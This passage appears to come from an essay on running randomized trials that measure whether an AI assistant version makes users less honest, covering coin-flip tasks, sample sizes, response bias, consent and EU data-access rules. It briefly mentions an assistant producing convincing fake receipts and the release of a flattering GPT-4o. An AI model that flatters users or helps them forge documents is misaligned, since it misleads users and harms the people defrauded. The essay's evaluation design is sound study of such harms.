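*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) comes closest to the right timing for measuring lasting effects on honesty. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade students to use AI while they studied, then tested everyone without AI about a week later. The study measured learning, but adding a private coin-flip task at the end of the second session would have made it a small test of honesty too.

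### A complete evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its assistant makes users more willing to lie. It randomly assigns users to the old or new version for four weeks. A few days after that period ends, a separate research company invites everyone in both groups to a short paid study. The invitation doesn't mention the assistant. It goes out by email because people who had stopped using the assistant wouldn't see a message inside the app.

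Each participant flips a coin in private and earns $2 for reporting the winning side. The form picks the winning side at random in case the coin favours one side. The form has no AI in it, so the test measures participants' own inclination to be honest. The company needs to know only which group each person belongs to, not what they said to the assistant.

The developer decides that it wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the lying rate from 30% to 32%. Half of honest people win, so the expected share of reported wins, $q$, rises from 65% to 66%. The number of reports needed in each group is about

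$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,q_1(1-q_1)+q_2(1-q_2)\,]}{(q_2-q_1)^2} = \frac{7.84\,(0.2275+0.2244)}{0.01^2} \approx 35{,}400$$

where 7.84 comes from the choice of 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. If one person in ten replies, the developer must invite 354,000 people from each group. The prizes would cost about $93,000 in total, which is little for a large AI company.

Suppose 23,010 of 35,400 people with the old version report a win, and 23,364 of 35,400 with the new one. Those 354 extra wins raise the estimated lying rate from 30% to 32%, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

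Other versions of the question need far larger samples:

| What the developer wants to detect | Completed reports per group | Invitations per group |
|---|---|---|
| A rise from 30% to 32% | 35,400 | 354,000 |
| The same effect, if a nudge changes use for only one person in five | 886,000 | 8.9 million |
| A rise from 1% to 1.1% | 15.7 million | 157 million |

In the middle row, the nudge shrinks the measured difference to a fifth of its size. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so it grows 25-fold. Almost no product has enough users for the last row, which requires inviting 157 million people from each of two groups. Together, they would have made up more than 60% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

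Rare lies need a different method. If auditors could tell which individual expense claims were false, they would need only about 163,000 claims per group to detect a rise in false claims from 1% to 1.1%. For common lies, using a die that pays only on a six would reduce the number of reports needed in the first row to about 13,800, provided that people lied as often for this rarer prize.

### When liars are likelier to reply

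With a 10% response rate, the result depends heavily on who replies. Suppose the new version has no effect on honesty, and 30% of users in both groups would lie. In the old group, everyone is equally likely to reply. In the new group, liars are 5% likelier to reply than honest people, so that 10.5% of them do instead of 10%. Perhaps the new version is better at suggesting ways to earn easy money, and the people who enjoy those suggestions also open emails about paid studies. The lying rate among people who reply in the new group is then

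$$\frac{0.30\times1.05}{0.30\times1.05+0.70} \approx 0.31$$

The new version appears to have raised the lying rate by one point, although no user has changed. With 35,400 reports per group, the 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, and the developer would rightly remain unsure. With a million reports per group, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.3 points, and the developer would be wrongly confident that the new version had increased lying.

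Comparing response rates is a weak check for this bias. In this example, 10.15% of the new group would reply, compared with 10% of the old group. With 354,000 invitations per group, the developer would find a statistically significant difference only a little more than half the time. The response rates could also match exactly while the bias got worse. If liars were 5% more likely to reply and honest people 2.1% less likely, the response rate would still be 10%, but the lying rate among those who replied would be 31.5%.

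The OpenAI and MIT trial began with 2,539 people and kept only 981. Some of the rules for counting as a finisher depended on what people did after random assignment. Voice users had to have at least ten conversations by voice, and nearly 70% of the finishers had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Someone who hated talking to a machine could have dropped out of a voice group or failed to qualify, but would have been content in a text group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in personality as well as in the version they used.

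Surveys inside a product miss people in other ways. Phang and colleagues also gave ChatGPT users a pop-up questionnaire about their relationship with the chatbot, and received 4,076 responses. The questionnaire appeared only on the website, although the voice mode they were studying had first been available only on phones. They warn that the people who chose to answer may not be typical.

### How wrong could the answer be?

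Researchers can calculate how far missing people might change a result. The most cautious method assumes nothing about how those people would behave. If 10% of a group reply and 30% of those would lie, the rate in the whole group could be anywhere from 3%, if nobody else would lie, to 93%, if everybody else would. When researchers compare two such groups, the effect of the new version could be anywhere from about −90 to +90 percentage points, which is too wide a range to base a decision on.

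In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed much narrower bounds that require an additional assumption. Suppose that 10.0% of people with the old version reply and 10.4% of people with the new one. If the new version can only make people more likely to reply, then 0.4/10.4, or about 3.8%, of the replies in the new group come from people who would have ignored the invitation if they had used the old version. We can't identify these people, but we can limit how much they could affect the results.

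Suppose the estimated lying rates are 30% with the old version and 32% with the new one. If all the extra people are liars, the new version's rate among people who would reply with either version is (0.32 − 0.038)/0.962, or 29.3%. If all the extra people are honest, it is 0.32/0.962, or 33.3%. The effect on people who would reply with either version is therefore between −0.7 and +3.3 points, before allowing for chance. A gap of less than half a point in response rates thus leaves even the direction of the effect uncertain.

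Lee's assumption also rules out the case in which liars reply more and honest people reply less. Rather than just calculate bounds for this problem, the developer would do better to prevent it by recruiting volunteers for both parts of the study before the lottery, when the version can't have influenced who agrees. If 80% of the volunteers then completed the coin flip, about 44,000 per group would be enough, and the most cautious bounds would shrink from about 90 points either way to about 20. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the result might not apply to everyone, but the comparison between versions would be much fairer.

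Another remedy is to randomly select a few thousand of the people who did not reply and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls and a larger fee for taking part. Their lying rate would show whether people who ignored the first email differ from those who answered it, and whether they differ by the same amount in both groups. The extra fee should not depend on the coin flip, because a larger prize for lying would change the test.

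### Users who influence each other

The worked evaluation treats each user separately, but users can influence each other. An employee with the new version may discover that it makes convincing fake receipts and show a colleague, who then keeps prompting the old version until it does the same. Suppose the new version raises the lying rate among its own users from 30% to 34%, and their example raises it among colleagues with the old version from 30% to 31%. The trial would find an effect of 3 points, although the new version made its users 4 points more likely to lie.

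A full launch could have a larger effect than either number, because every employee would then learn from colleagues who have the new version. It could also have a smaller effect, because if false claims became common, the employer might start checking receipts and everybody would become more careful. A trial that gives the new version to a few thousand scattered users would not trigger these checks.

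One answer is to hold the lottery between workplaces, so that colleagues all have the same version. This takes more people, because colleagues tend to resemble each other and the fiftieth person from an office adds less information than the first person from a new one. The sample has to grow by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of participants per workplace and $\rho$ is the correlation between colleagues' reports. With 50 participants per workplace and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, and the 35,400 reports per group become about 70,000.

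The developer could also measure the influence directly by giving the new version to nobody in some workplaces, half the staff in others and everyone in the rest. If people with the old version lie at different rates in workplaces where nobody has the new version and workplaces where half the staff do, the difference must come from their colleagues or from chance. This wouldn't capture advice that spreads through social media, because it reaches every workplace at once.

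### Consent

Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional well-being, especially one that tests for harm. The case for consent is at least as strong when a developer assigns people to an assistant that may make them less honest, since a person who picks up a habit of lying could lose a job over it.

Developers already change their assistants often without asking users. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o to all its users after a few expert testers had said it felt slightly off. A four-week trial with 70,000 volunteers would have exposed far fewer people. When a developer doesn't know which of two versions is better and would otherwise release the new one to everyone, assigning the versions by lottery adds little risk and could prevent much harm. This argument doesn't justify testing a version built to corrupt people, or one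 that has already encouraged fraud in tests. The developer should fix such a version rather than try it on users to measure the damage.

People who know that a study is about honesty may behave better, which makes it hard to get informed consent without affecting the results. The developer could truthfully tell volunteers that the research is about how AI affects decisions, that they may get different versions of the assistant, and that other researchers may contact them later. After the coin flip, the developer would explain its purpose and let people withdraw their results. An ethics board would have to decide whether withholding the purpose until then was acceptable, though it might be reassured that a single private flip can't expose anyone as a liar.

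Employers and other people the participants might lie to have not consented to the trial. It should therefore be short, and an independent monitor should be able to stop it. The coin flip comes too late to serve as a warning, so the monitor would need to watch for other signs during the four weeks, such as a jump in requests for fake documents.

### Who could run it, and who would publish it

The developer is the only organization that can easily assign versions to hundreds of thousands of ordinary users, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result, so it should register its plan in advance. If it could choose which of 20 independent subgroups to report, and nothing had changed in any of them, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a significant effect. The OpenAI and MIT researchers registered their main questions after a pilot with about 100 people. A plan for the coin-flip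 trial should also specify how to treat people who don't reply, how large an effect would delay the launch, and when the developer will publish the result, whatever it is.

Outside researchers could recruit their own participants and give them accounts with different versions, as the OpenAI and MIT team did. That team paid $100 to each person who finished. At that rate, 70,800 completed reports would cost about $7 million, and the developer would still have to cooperate if the new version was not yet public. A large employer could run a cheaper test on its own staff by assigning two versions at random and auditing a sample of expense claims from each group. But employees might find it hard to refuse, and they would have good reason to fear how the company used the audits.

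The results would probably be more credible if several organizations split the work than if one did it all. The developer would run the lottery, a research company would collect the coin flips, and a university team would receive the two lists of reports and publish the comparison.

### What European rules allow

The EU's Digital Services Act is the most promising legal route for outsiders. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" ChatGPT creates and submit to independent audits. Assistants below the size threshold don't have these duties.

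The same law lets approved researchers request data that a company keeps private. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2025), which sets out the procedure, lists the results of A/B tests among the data they can request. A/B tests provide the random assignment that a study of honesty needs. National regulators normally have 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to pass a request on to the company. The company can ask for changes, but it can't refuse on the basis of commercial interests alone.

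This is real progress, but researchers who want to use it to study honesty face several obstacles. They must show that their project concerns one of the law's systemic risks. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists these as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and well-being, among others. The list does not include users' honesty. A team studying fake receipts would have to argue that the receipts are illegal content, or perhaps that they threaten consumer protection, and a regulator might disagree.

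It is also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

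Researchers must describe the data they want, and show that they need it, without having seen it. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this problem the "data standoff". Companies are supposed to help by publishing catalogues of their data, but *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) still found significant legal, technical and organizational barriers. The companies' public reports are not an easy substitute for the data. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe them as long, legalistic and often hard to understand, and built a searchable library to help people use them.

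The biggest obstacle is that the law gives researchers access only to data that already exist. If OpenAI's tests record whether users liked a model but not whether they became less honest, a successful request will produce only ratings. The access procedure does not require a company to add a measure of honesty, such as a coin-flip task, to its next test.
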